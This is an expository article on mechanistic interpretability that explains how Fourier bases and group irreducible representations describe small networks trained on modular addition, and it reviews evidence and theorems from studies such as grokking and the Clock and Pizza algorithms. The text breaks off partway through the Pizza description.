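# When Fourier and other mathematical bases match a neural network's internal representation

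## What it means for a basis to match a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Training adjusts thousands to billions of numbers until the network performs well, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers have to reconstruct it, often by describing the network's internal numbers in coordinates taken from mathematics. For instance, a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo a prime turned out to use sine and cosine waves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), points out that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

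A description of this kind may capture how the network computes, but it may also reflect a pattern in the data, the statistical method, or what the analyst hoped to find. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms. A *basis* is a set of vectors or functions whose weighted sums can produce every element of a space, each in exactly one way. *Frame* is a looser term for the coordinates or family of functions an analyst chooses to describe a network, whether or not they form a basis.

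### Activations as vectors

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*. A *neuron* is one entry of the list at a layer where the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

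The same vector has different coordinates in different bases. Suppose two activations have the values 3 and 1. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about 2.83 and −1.41. Other angles give other coordinates, so even in two dimensions there are infinitely many bases to choose from. In many parts of a network, the outputs don't determine which basis to use. Rotating the activations between two purely linear steps, and building the opposite rotation into the weights of the second step, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

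Neurons are a partial exception. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the activations just before it changes the result. This is some reason to treat the neuron axes as the natural ones, but the idea has not held up very well in practice. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes neurons and heads as coordinates that the architecture supplies, and features as hypotheses about the variables that the model uses.

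When a task has a short list of possible inputs, activations can also be viewed as functions on those inputs. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the embedding table has one column for each number's vector. Each row then holds the value of one coordinate for all p numbers, which makes it a function on the inputs. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, a study of small networks trained to combine permutations, read their embedding tables row by row for this reason. The Fourier basis is a basis for such functions, so it describes how an activation varies from input to input.

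### The discrete Fourier transform

Take the numbers from 0 to p − 1, with addition that wraps round at p as the hours do on a clock, and let p be odd. For each whole number k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 there is a cosine wave, cos(2πkx/p), and a sine wave, sin(2πkx/p), which go through k full cycles as x runs once round the numbers. The number k is the frequency. Frequency 0 is the constant function. The discrete Fourier transform measures how far a function f resembles each wave by multiplying the two together, value by value, and adding up:

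A(k) = Σ f(x) cos(2πkx/p)

B(k) = Σ f(x) sin(2πkx/p)

The strength of frequency k in f is √(A(k)² + B(k)²). The relative sizes and signs of A(k) and B(k) give the phase, which is where the wave peaks. Textbooks usually combine the two sums into a single complex number, Σ f(x) e^(−2πikx/p), which contains the same information.

Two functions with p = 7 illustrate what the transform does. The first is a pure cosine of frequency 2. Its values at x = 0 through 6 are 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22, and the pattern in them is not obvious. The second is a spike that equals 1 at x = 3 and 0 everywhere else.

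| Function on 0 to 6 | Strength at frequency 0 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of frequency 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Spike at x = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Describing the cosine takes all seven numbers in the ordinary list but only one frequency in the Fourier basis. The spike has only one nonzero entry in the list, but its Fourier description contains every frequency at equal strength. A function is *sparse in a basis* when a few of the basis elements describe it accurately, so sparsity depends on both the function and the basis.

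The Fourier basis suits addition because of how waves behave under shifts. Adding c to every input shifts the wave of frequency k by 360kc/p degrees of its cycle and leaves its frequency unchanged. Zhao explains that, in complex notation, the value of this wave at a + b is the product of its values at a and b. Adding numbers becomes adding angles, so one rule covers all p² pairs of inputs. This makes waves an efficient way to do modular addition, but, as Zhao notes, that does not show that a given network learns this compact solution in training.

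### Groups, cosets and irreducible representations

The numbers modulo p under addition form a *group*, which is a set with an operation that combines two elements into a third and can always be undone. A group must also have an element that changes nothing, and the way a long combination is bracketed must not affect the result. Two small groups are enough to introduce the remaining ideas. One is addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face. The other, written S₃, is the six shuffles of three objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Order doesn't matter when adding on the clock, but it can matter for shuffles, since swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

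A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group, and a *coset* is a shifted copy of it. Within the numbers modulo 12, the set {0, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup. Adding 1 to its members gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three cosets sort the twelve numbers by their remainder modulo 3. In S₃, the two shuffles that leave the third object in place form a subgroup. It can be shifted in two ways, which sort the six shuffles into three pairs differently. If the subgroup's shuffles are performed before another shuffle, all members of the resulting coset send the object in place 3 to the same place. If they are performed after it, all members of the coset fill place 3 with the object from the same starting place.

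A *representation* writes each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's operation. The obvious representation of S₃ attaches a number to each object and uses 3-by-3 matrices of zeros and ones to rearrange the list of three numbers. It can be split into smaller representations because shuffling never changes the sum of the numbers, so a list that sums to zero still sums to zero afterwards. Kleshchev (2014), in *Essén Lectures*, a set of graduate notes, shows that along the new axes (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), all six matrices split into a 1-by-1 block and a 2-by-2 block. The definition requires one change of axes to work for every element at once, as *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) explains in its review of the theory.

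The 2-by-2 block does not split any further. Its matrices act on a plane as the three rotations and three reflections of an equilateral triangle, and no line in the plane is mapped to itself by all six. A representation that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks is an *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*. S₃ has three irreps. The first assigns 1 to every shuffle. The second, called the sign representation, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The third is the two-dimensional block. For any finite group, the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the size of the group, and here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

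Irreps are simpler on the clock because the order of addition doesn't matter. Kleshchev shows that a group with this property has only one-dimensional irreps over the complex numbers, and as many of them as it has elements. For addition modulo 12, these are the twelve complex waves e^(2πikx/12), with k from 0 to 11. The waves for k and 12 − k turn at the same speed in opposite directions, and in real numbers the pair spans one plane, which each step of the clock rotates by 30k degrees. The twelve-dimensional space of functions on the clock therefore divides into the Fourier components, which are the constant function, the function that alternates between 1 and −1, and five planes. The Fourier basis is thus the special case of irreps for a cycle. Irreps extend the same idea to groups such as the shuffles, where each "frequency" is a block of matrix entries.

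Cosets and irreps are different descriptions, but an activation that tracks cosets can look very sparse in irreps even if the network's calculation uses no irrep matrices. On the clock, a function that depends only on the remainder modulo 3 contains only the constant and frequency 4. In S₃, the function that is 1 when the third object stays put and 0 otherwise is the constant 1/3 plus a part that lies wholly in the two-dimensional irrep, with no sign component. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that a function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup has no component in any irrep where the subgroup leaves no direction fixed.

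### What the mathematics settles and what it leaves open

The seven-number example had seven values to describe and seven Fourier coefficients to do it with: one for the constant, and two for each of the three frequencies. This is no coincidence. Every function on the numbers modulo p is a weighted sum of the waves, and the formula that recovers it from its coefficients (for odd p) is

f(x) = A(0)/p + (2/p) Σ [A(k) cos(2πkx/p) + B(k) sin(2πkx/p)],

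with the sum running over k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Stander and colleagues give the corresponding formula for any finite group, with irreps in place of waves. So the embeddings of an untrained network, which are random numbers, have an exact Fourier description too. So does a list of telephone numbers. That somebody can write a network's activations in Fourier terms is no evidence at all about the network.

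Sparsity can be evidence that a basis matches a network, because most functions are not sparse, but it needs a baseline, and the right one is not always obvious. With p = 101 there are fifty frequencies, and in pure random noise each holds 2% of the variance on average. Five frequencies chosen in advance would therefore hold 10% on average, but the five strongest, chosen after looking at the data, hold about 32% if the noise is independent and normally distributed. A trained network in which five frequencies carry 95% is far above that baseline, but 40% would be less impressive. The baseline also depends on the size of the blocks. In S₃, the two-dimensional irrep accounts for four of the five dimensions that remain after the constant is removed, so it would hold 80% of the variance of noise on average. Beating the noise baseline is still not conclusive, because real data are seldom noise,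 and some common methods turn smooth data into sine waves even when no network is involved.

The other limit concerns axes. Suppose that frequency k is present in an embedding table. Its contribution to the embedding of the number x then has the form

u cos(2πkx/p) + v sin(2πkx/p),

where u and v are two vectors in activation space. As x varies, this contribution moves round an ellipse (a circle, if u and v are perpendicular and equally long) in the plane that u and v span. Now start the waves from a different point, say from x = 2. The cosine and the sine become mixtures of the old ones, and u and v change accordingly, but the plane they span stays the same, and so does the ellipse. The mathematics of addition picks out the plane. It gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes inside it, and a statement such as "this direction encodes the cosine and that one the sine" is partly a statement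 about where the analyst put zero.

The same holds for irreps. Kleshchev's two axes for the plane in S₃, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), meet at 120 degrees. Someone else might prefer the perpendicular pair (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2). Every shuffle except the one that changes nothing then has a different matrix, even though the irrep and the plane are the same. An individual matrix entry therefore means little. Some quantities don't depend on the choice of axes, including the share of a function's variance that falls in a block and the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries (its *trace*). The trace is 2 for the shuffle that changes nothing, 0 for each swap and −1 for each three-way rotation.

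A plane could still have special axes. A ReLU layer could well favour certain phases, because it acts on each neuron separately, but an analyst would have to discover this by examining the particular network's neurons. Group theory supplies only the list of planes and blocks, and which of them a network uses, if any, depends on its training.

### Three claims about a network

People who say a network "uses a Fourier basis" may mean that its activations are sparse in that basis, that some quantity in the basis can be read out of the activations, or that the network computes with that quantity. Each claim needs different evidence, and the tools used to support one often provide little evidence for the next.

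To check for sparsity, an analyst who already has a frame in mind can apply the transform and look at the shares. An analyst without one often uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of activations varies most and ranks them by variance. If the points form a ring when plotted along the first two directions, that suggests a periodic variable. But a direction's variance may not reflect how much it matters to the output. Sharkey and colleagues also note that PCA can never find more directions than the space has dimensions, while a network may store more features than that.

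A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is there in an accessible form. But a probe can succeed even on random vectors. If each of 101 numbers is given a random vector with 128 entries, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear probe fitted to all 101 can reproduce any function of the numbers perfectly, including sine waves. This is the completeness problem again, and the usual remedy is to test the probe on inputs it has not seen. Even a probe that passes this test only detects a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues and Zhao both stress that a network may carry a quantity in its activations and never use it.

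Most readers care about the claim about computation, which is also the hardest to establish. Stander and colleagues found that the weights of their permutation networks were concentrated on a few irreps, but they found no evidence that the networks multiplied the corresponding matrices, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Sharkey and colleagues think the field has often drawn conclusions about mechanisms too quickly, and call "conflating hypotheses with conclusions" regrettably commonplace. Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that a pattern reflects how it computes.

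The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means removing a component of the weights or activations and measuring how much performance drops. One can delete a single frequency from a network's embeddings, or keep only that frequency and check whether it is enough for the network to perform well. A large drop after a deletion suggests that the component mattered, but it may also occur because the deletion gave later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

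An *interchange intervention* is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from the other, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds a and b modulo p using the angles at a few *key frequencies*, the ones that carry nearly all of its weights or activations. The researcher runs it once with a = 3 and once with a = 8, then copies the activations in the planes for those frequencies from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should go up by 5 modulo p, whatever b is. A vaguer hypothesis, such as that these planes are "involved in" addition, would predict only that the answer changes.

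Zhao points out that a successful transplant does not show that the transplanted part is the only cause of the behaviour. The part may also be relevant even if the transplant fails, because a second pathway may carry the same information or the transplanted values may not fit with the rest of the activations. Zhao advises combining transplants with ablations, fresh inputs and control swaps of unrelated parts.

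## Modular addition: a Fourier description that survived testing

Work on one small transformer strongly influenced the practice of describing networks in Fourier terms. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights and activations how it did so. They argued for all three claims set out above: the network is sparse in the Fourier basis, its activations contain readable sines and cosines of the sum, and it uses them to compute its answers.

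A transformer alternates layers of attention heads with layers of neurons, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). This one had a single layer of each kind, with four heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It received three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produced a score, or *logit*, for each of the 113 possible answers. The number with the highest logit was the network's answer. Each number had its own entry in an embedding table that started out random, so the table did not initially encode that 5 comes after 4, or that 0 comes after 112.

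The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using *weight decay*, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them, but it still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs reached nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it *grokking*. The delay made the network attractive to study, because something in its weights must have changed long after it had got every training example right.

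### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure they found the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Write w for 2πk/p, where k is one of the key frequencies. For each such k, the network does the following:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number is now a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into the point for the sum:
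   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the key frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because a full turn around the circle leaves the cosine unchanged. Step 3 is also easy for a network, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that it can store as weights. Only step 2 requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

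Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and the number 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the point for the number 2. Steps 3 and 4 then score the candidates:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
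| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the nearest rivals is only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and mostly have opposite signs elsewhere.

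With p = 113, a single frequency is nearly useless in practice, because whichever one the network used, some wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those that are off by 8. Frequency 35 gives those same answers a score of −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule them out. Other wrong answers score high at both frequencies, and a third frequency can rule those out.

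### The evidence

The first line of evidence is periodicity. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embedding table and found noticeable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies. In a table of random numbers, all 56 strengths would be nearly equal, because each pools 128 rows. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency can therefore be present in the activations without contributing much to the answer. The attention heads are also periodic. The share of each head's attention that goes to *a*, as a function of the two inputs, follows a wave of a single frequency, which explains about 98 to 99% of the variance.

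The second line of evidence comes from the output weights. The network has two matrices between the neurons and the logits, with no nonlinearity between them, so the researchers multiplied them into a single 113 by 512 map. This map could have used up to 113 independent directions in the space of neurons, but it used about ten, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. The remainder had under 0.55% of the map's norm. Along each of the ten directions, a single term, either cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

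This is better evidence than a linear probe would have given, because the directions came from the network's own output weights, so they are the directions through which the neurons affect the answer.

Five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all pairs. Part of this fit comes from the task. Logits that depend only on how far c is from a + b can be written as a sum of waves in a + b − c whatever the mechanism, because the Fourier basis can express any function. But the task does not guarantee that five frequencies are enough. The logits of a network that gave the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0 would contain all 56 frequencies at equal strength, like the spike in the previous section.

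Third, the researchers fitted each neuron's activity with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which allows terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). For 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons also contained almost only that frequency. So the circuit is divided by frequency, and the division largely follows the neuron axes.

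The last line of evidence is ablation, with results reported as losses. Training reduces the loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. The intact network's loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
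| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The last two rows are the most informative, because they show that the ten directions are enough by themselves and that without them the network does worse than a uniform guess over the 113 answers, which would have a loss of 4.73. The network was already almost always right and could only become more confident, so the improvements in the table matter less than they may seem to.

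These results are strong, but the ablations mostly target the end of the network. Deleting a frequency from the logits tests what the output is made of but reveals little about how earlier layers produced it. The tests also include only deletions and approximations, not interchange interventions.

### Following the circuit through training

The description also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues computed two further losses at earlier stages of training. The *restricted loss* keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, so it falls once the Fourier circuit begins to work. The *excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs, so it stays low while the network relies on memorization.

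Until about pass 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as expected of memorisation. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. The network was forming the Fourier circuit while it still held the memorised answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only then. The sudden change in accuracy therefore followed a long, gradual change in the weights. These measures could not have forecast the jump, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track.

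The role of weight decay is less certain than this account suggests. The transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation (a training method that discourages complicated solutions). But *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, in a simpler network with a different loss. Weight decay may speed up grokking, or matter only in some set-ups. Grokking also depends on the amount of data, since transformers trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away.

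### Other runs and a recurrent network

To check the result in other networks, Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points. They found three or four key frequencies in each, though the frequencies varied from network to network. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109.

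The Fourier description fit some runs less well. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, two key frequencies explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, used between five and nine frequencies, and their embedding tables were not sparse in the Fourier basis at all. The researchers suggest that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to store information redundantly. Changing the training method could therefore obscure the clearest sign of the circuit on the same task.

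The Fourier description held up better when the architecture changed. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113, again with 30% of the pairs. A recurrent network has no attention heads and reads one token at a time, updating a single list of activations, here with 256 entries. Six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated at every stage, from the embeddings to the output. The output matrix needed only twelve components, which formed six pairs with one main frequency each. The final activations matched sines and cosines of the sum with relative errors below 2%.

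Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output weights. Taking out any one of the six left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Taking them out one after another gave this:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.885% |

The final figure is chance, or 1 in 113. This is consistent with the transformer result, where losing a single key frequency raised the loss. In the example with p = 7, the right answer still has the highest score without frequency 2, but by a smaller margin. Whether a frequency counts as "necessary" therefore depends on whether one measures loss or accuracy. Components paired neatly with frequencies only at the output. In the recurrent network's other matrices, individual components mixed several frequencies, although each matrix as a whole was still sparse.

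### How the MLP multiplies

Step 2 of the algorithm remained partly unexplained. An attention head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times some content, and both may depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads cancelled each other's variation and amplified all five frequencies. So at least the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must have come from the MLP.

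But a ReLU has no built-in way to multiply. The polynomial fits show that most neurons contain products of sines and cosines, but not how a layer of ReLUs produces them. Another 79 neurons did not meet the 85% threshold. The evidence that the network works with angles at five frequencies is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of combining them. Later researchers proposed rival accounts of the combining step, known as the Clock and the Pizza.

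Gromov studied a network in which the multiplication is easy to follow. It has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weights are waves, so that its input is cos A + cos B, where A is wa plus some phase φ₁ and B is wb plus some phase φ₂. Squaring gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) contains the sum. If the neuron's output weights are also a wave, with phase φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, this term becomes a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), and the contributions from all the neurons add up. The unwanted terms keep a random phase that differs between neurons, so they largely cancel in a wide network. With enough neurons, the resulting formula for the weights solves modular addition to any desired accuracy. The formula also works with ReLUs, but needs a wider network.

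### Why training finds waves

Gromov compared networks trained on addition modulo 97 with the formula. Their weights were periodic, and their phases came close to satisfying φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The same approach covers any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p, such as a² + b². Networks could also learn to multiply modulo p, but Gromov had no formula for their weights. Networks trained on the function a³ + ab² + b failed to generalise even when they had seen more than 90% of the pairs.

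Fourier analysis of modular multiplication requires putting the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which is every number except zero. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6, so the natural waves for multiplication run along this reordered list. An analyst who kept the numbers in their usual order could take the Fourier transform of a network that is perfectly periodic along the list and see no sparsity.

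A formula that works does not explain why training should prefer it. There are other solutions, including some that get every pair right with weights that are not sparse in the Fourier basis. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give an example of one, and then show what is better about the waves. They consider the *margin*, which is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival on the worst pair, for a fixed total size of the weights. They prove that every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

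- Each neuron uses a single frequency, with phases that obey Gromov's rule.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property follows from a short calculation. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the answers. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the three sets. The squares of these strengths can only add up to a fixed total. Because each term is a product of three strengths, splitting that total evenly between two frequencies shrinks each term to 35% of what a single frequency would contribute, so the two together reach only 71%.

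The network as a whole, by contrast, gets a larger lead from using more frequencies. In the example with p = 7, adding frequency 3 would give all six wrong answers a score of −0.5 and raise the lead to 3.5. Under the theorem's measure of size, splitting a fixed budget equally among n frequencies gives each one 1/n of the output, so the lead is 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three.

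The theorem assumes that the network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, no biases and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. It also assumes that p is an odd prime, that training covers all p² pairs, and that the size of the weights is measured by a particular norm, different from the one behind ordinary weight decay. The best solution under a vanishingly small penalty on this norm has the largest margin, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it. In experiments with squaring neurons, gradient descent came close to the largest margin, and each neuron's input weights had almost exactly one frequency.

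With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power. The other 10% may not be just noise. In tests of hand-built networks, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that ReLU networks add more accurately when their input weights are square waves than when they are sine waves, and that the reverse is true for squaring neurons. The paper suggests this may be why ReLU networks drift towards square waves in training. A square wave has about 81% of its power at its main frequency and the rest at multiples of it. Sine waves may therefore be a good basis for describing these neurons without matching their weights exactly.

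Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for other groups, with irreps in place of frequencies. Each neuron's weights lie in a single irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one appears somewhere in the network. The theorem assumes that the irreps are real and that, for every group element except the identity, a weighted sum of its traces in the non-trivial irreps is negative. Each trace is weighted by the irrep's dimension to the power 1.5. In S₃ the sum is −1 for a swap and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for a rotation of all three objects, so the condition holds. It also holds for S₄ and S₅. In groups where the sum condition fails, each neuron still specialises in one irrep, but the network may leave some irreps out.

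### Symmetry without training

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) derives waves without relying on training or margins. It starts from a network that is *invariant* to a group, meaning that its output stays the same when the group acts on its input. For example, a rotation-invariant image classifier gives a picture the same label however the picture is rotated. For the clock, shifting the input by one step has the same effect as shifting the weights by one step the other way. Since the output does not change, the shifted weights must define the same function as the original ones. If the only weights that define this function are the originals multiplied by a complex number of size 1, then each weight equals the previous one turned through a fixed angle, so the weights form a complex wave.

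The general theorem holds for any finite group. Under it, each unit's weights are an irrep, up to one fixed matrix, if the network is invariant and meets three other conditions. First, shifts of the input must be equivalent to opposite shifts of the weights. Second, if two settings of the weights have equal norms and give the same output, they must differ only by a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of a rotation) in each unit. Third, each unit's weights must span its whole output space. If the weights are also orthonormal, they form the complete Fourier transform. Marchetti and colleagues work with complex weights and show that the conditions hold for some specially designed networks and for single fully connected layers, but only partly for ordinary deep networks.

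The theorem fits modular addition slightly awkwardly, because adding 1 to a changes the answer unless b goes down by 1 at the same time. The theorem also assumes invariance, so it can't be used to predict whether training will produce it. It is most informative about tasks where a symmetry should not affect the output. For those tasks, one can still recover the group's whole multiplication table from the network's weights if the network is close enough to invariant and the weights are close enough to orthonormal.

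*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that non-neural models can also show delayed generalisation, or grokking, on modular arithmetic. It reports that they do this using the average gradient outer product, a matrix that summarises how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its inputs. An explanation of grokking that depended on the details of attention or neurons would therefore be too narrow.

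### A proof about gradient descent

The most direct explanation of why training finds these solutions came in 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analysed how a network with squaring neurons learns to add. He, Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite group in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). They prove that, from a random start, each neuron's weights converge with probability 1 to a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate. If the irrep consists of matrices rather than single numbers, the neuron's coefficients also converge to rank one, so the neuron uses only a small part of the irrep's block.

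The proof uses the same product of three strengths that appears in the margin calculation. While the logits are small, reducing the loss amounts to increasing the sum of these products, with each neuron's three sets of weights held at a fixed length. He and colleagues classify all the points where this process could stop. The points that mix several irreps are unstable, and a random start almost never leads to them. At the remaining points, each neuron has one irrep.

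For addition, they also found that when a neuron's phases are already aligned, the frequency with the largest initial strength comes to dominate, and its advantage over the others grows exponentially. The random starting weights therefore determine such a neuron's key frequencies, which is consistent with different runs of the transformer ending up with different ones. In experiments with the shuffles of four objects, the larger irreps came to dominate more often, apparently because a random start gives them more of the initial weight.

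The assumptions are again restrictive. The neurons square their inputs, and training has two stages, first adjusting the directions of the weights and then only their scale. The convergence theorem applies to an approximate loss. The researchers prove that training on the true loss follows nearly the same path for any fixed length of time, but their error bound grows as training goes on. The network also sees every pair during training, so there are no unseen pairs on which to observe grokking. He and colleagues list grokking as an open problem.

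They prove that the finished network gets every answer right only for groups in which order doesn't matter and no irrep except the trivial one is its own complex conjugate. Addition modulo 113 meets these conditions, but addition modulo 12 does not, because its frequency 6 alternates between 1 and −1 and so is its own conjugate. Even when the conditions are met, the network gives some weight to wrong answers if both inputs share one embedding table. The logits are then proportional, up to a constant, to 2 for the right answer plus 1 for each of the answers 2a and 2b. For a = 5 and b = 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 2, while 3 and 1 score 1 each. The scores for wrong answers come from the terms ½cos 2A and ½cos 2B in the squared expression, which no longer cancel when the two inputs have the same phase.

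### How many frequencies

The theorems match the experiments on individual neurons but not on the network as a whole. The margin theorem requires the network to use every frequency, and He and colleagues prove that a very wide network spreads its neurons evenly over all of them. But the transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies, and related networks sometimes used as few as two.

Weight decay probably accounts for some of the gap, since it favours solutions that occupy few dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways for a classifier to arrange its output weights for K possible answers. The weights can all be equally far apart, which takes K − 1 dimensions, or lie around a circle, which takes two. The first arrangement lowers the loss by an amount that stays bounded as K grows, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount proportional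 to K. The circle is therefore the better solution overall when weight decay is above a threshold that shrinks like 1/K.

Their account, by contrast, allows too few frequencies. Its central theorems assume that the network's output weights already lie in a plane, which has room for only one frequency. For K = 97 and unit weights, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of about 0.002, so the network would need very large weights to be confident. A compromise between a few frequencies with large weights and many with small weights seems a plausible reason for the three to eight frequencies that researchers usually find. None of these theorems derives that number, so for now researchers have to measure it in each network they train.

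## Modular addition again: one basis, several proposed algorithms

The Fourier description of Nanda and colleagues' transformer left open exactly how the network combines a and b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can do this in at least two ways. The two networks they compared had the same kind of embeddings and both added correctly, so knowing the basis was not enough to tell which procedure a network used. Other researchers have since disputed whether the two procedures are really different.

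### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs for training. Model B had ordinary attention, in which the weight a head gives each token can depend on the inputs. Model A had fixed attention weights, so its attention could do little more than add the two embeddings and pass the sum to the MLP. Both models placed the numbers on circles, one for each key frequency k, with the number a at angle wa, where w is again 2πk/p.

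They called the Fourier multiplication algorithm of the previous section the *Clock*, because it adds the angles of a and b as one adds hours on a dial. Their alternative, the *Pizza*, works with points inside the circle:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
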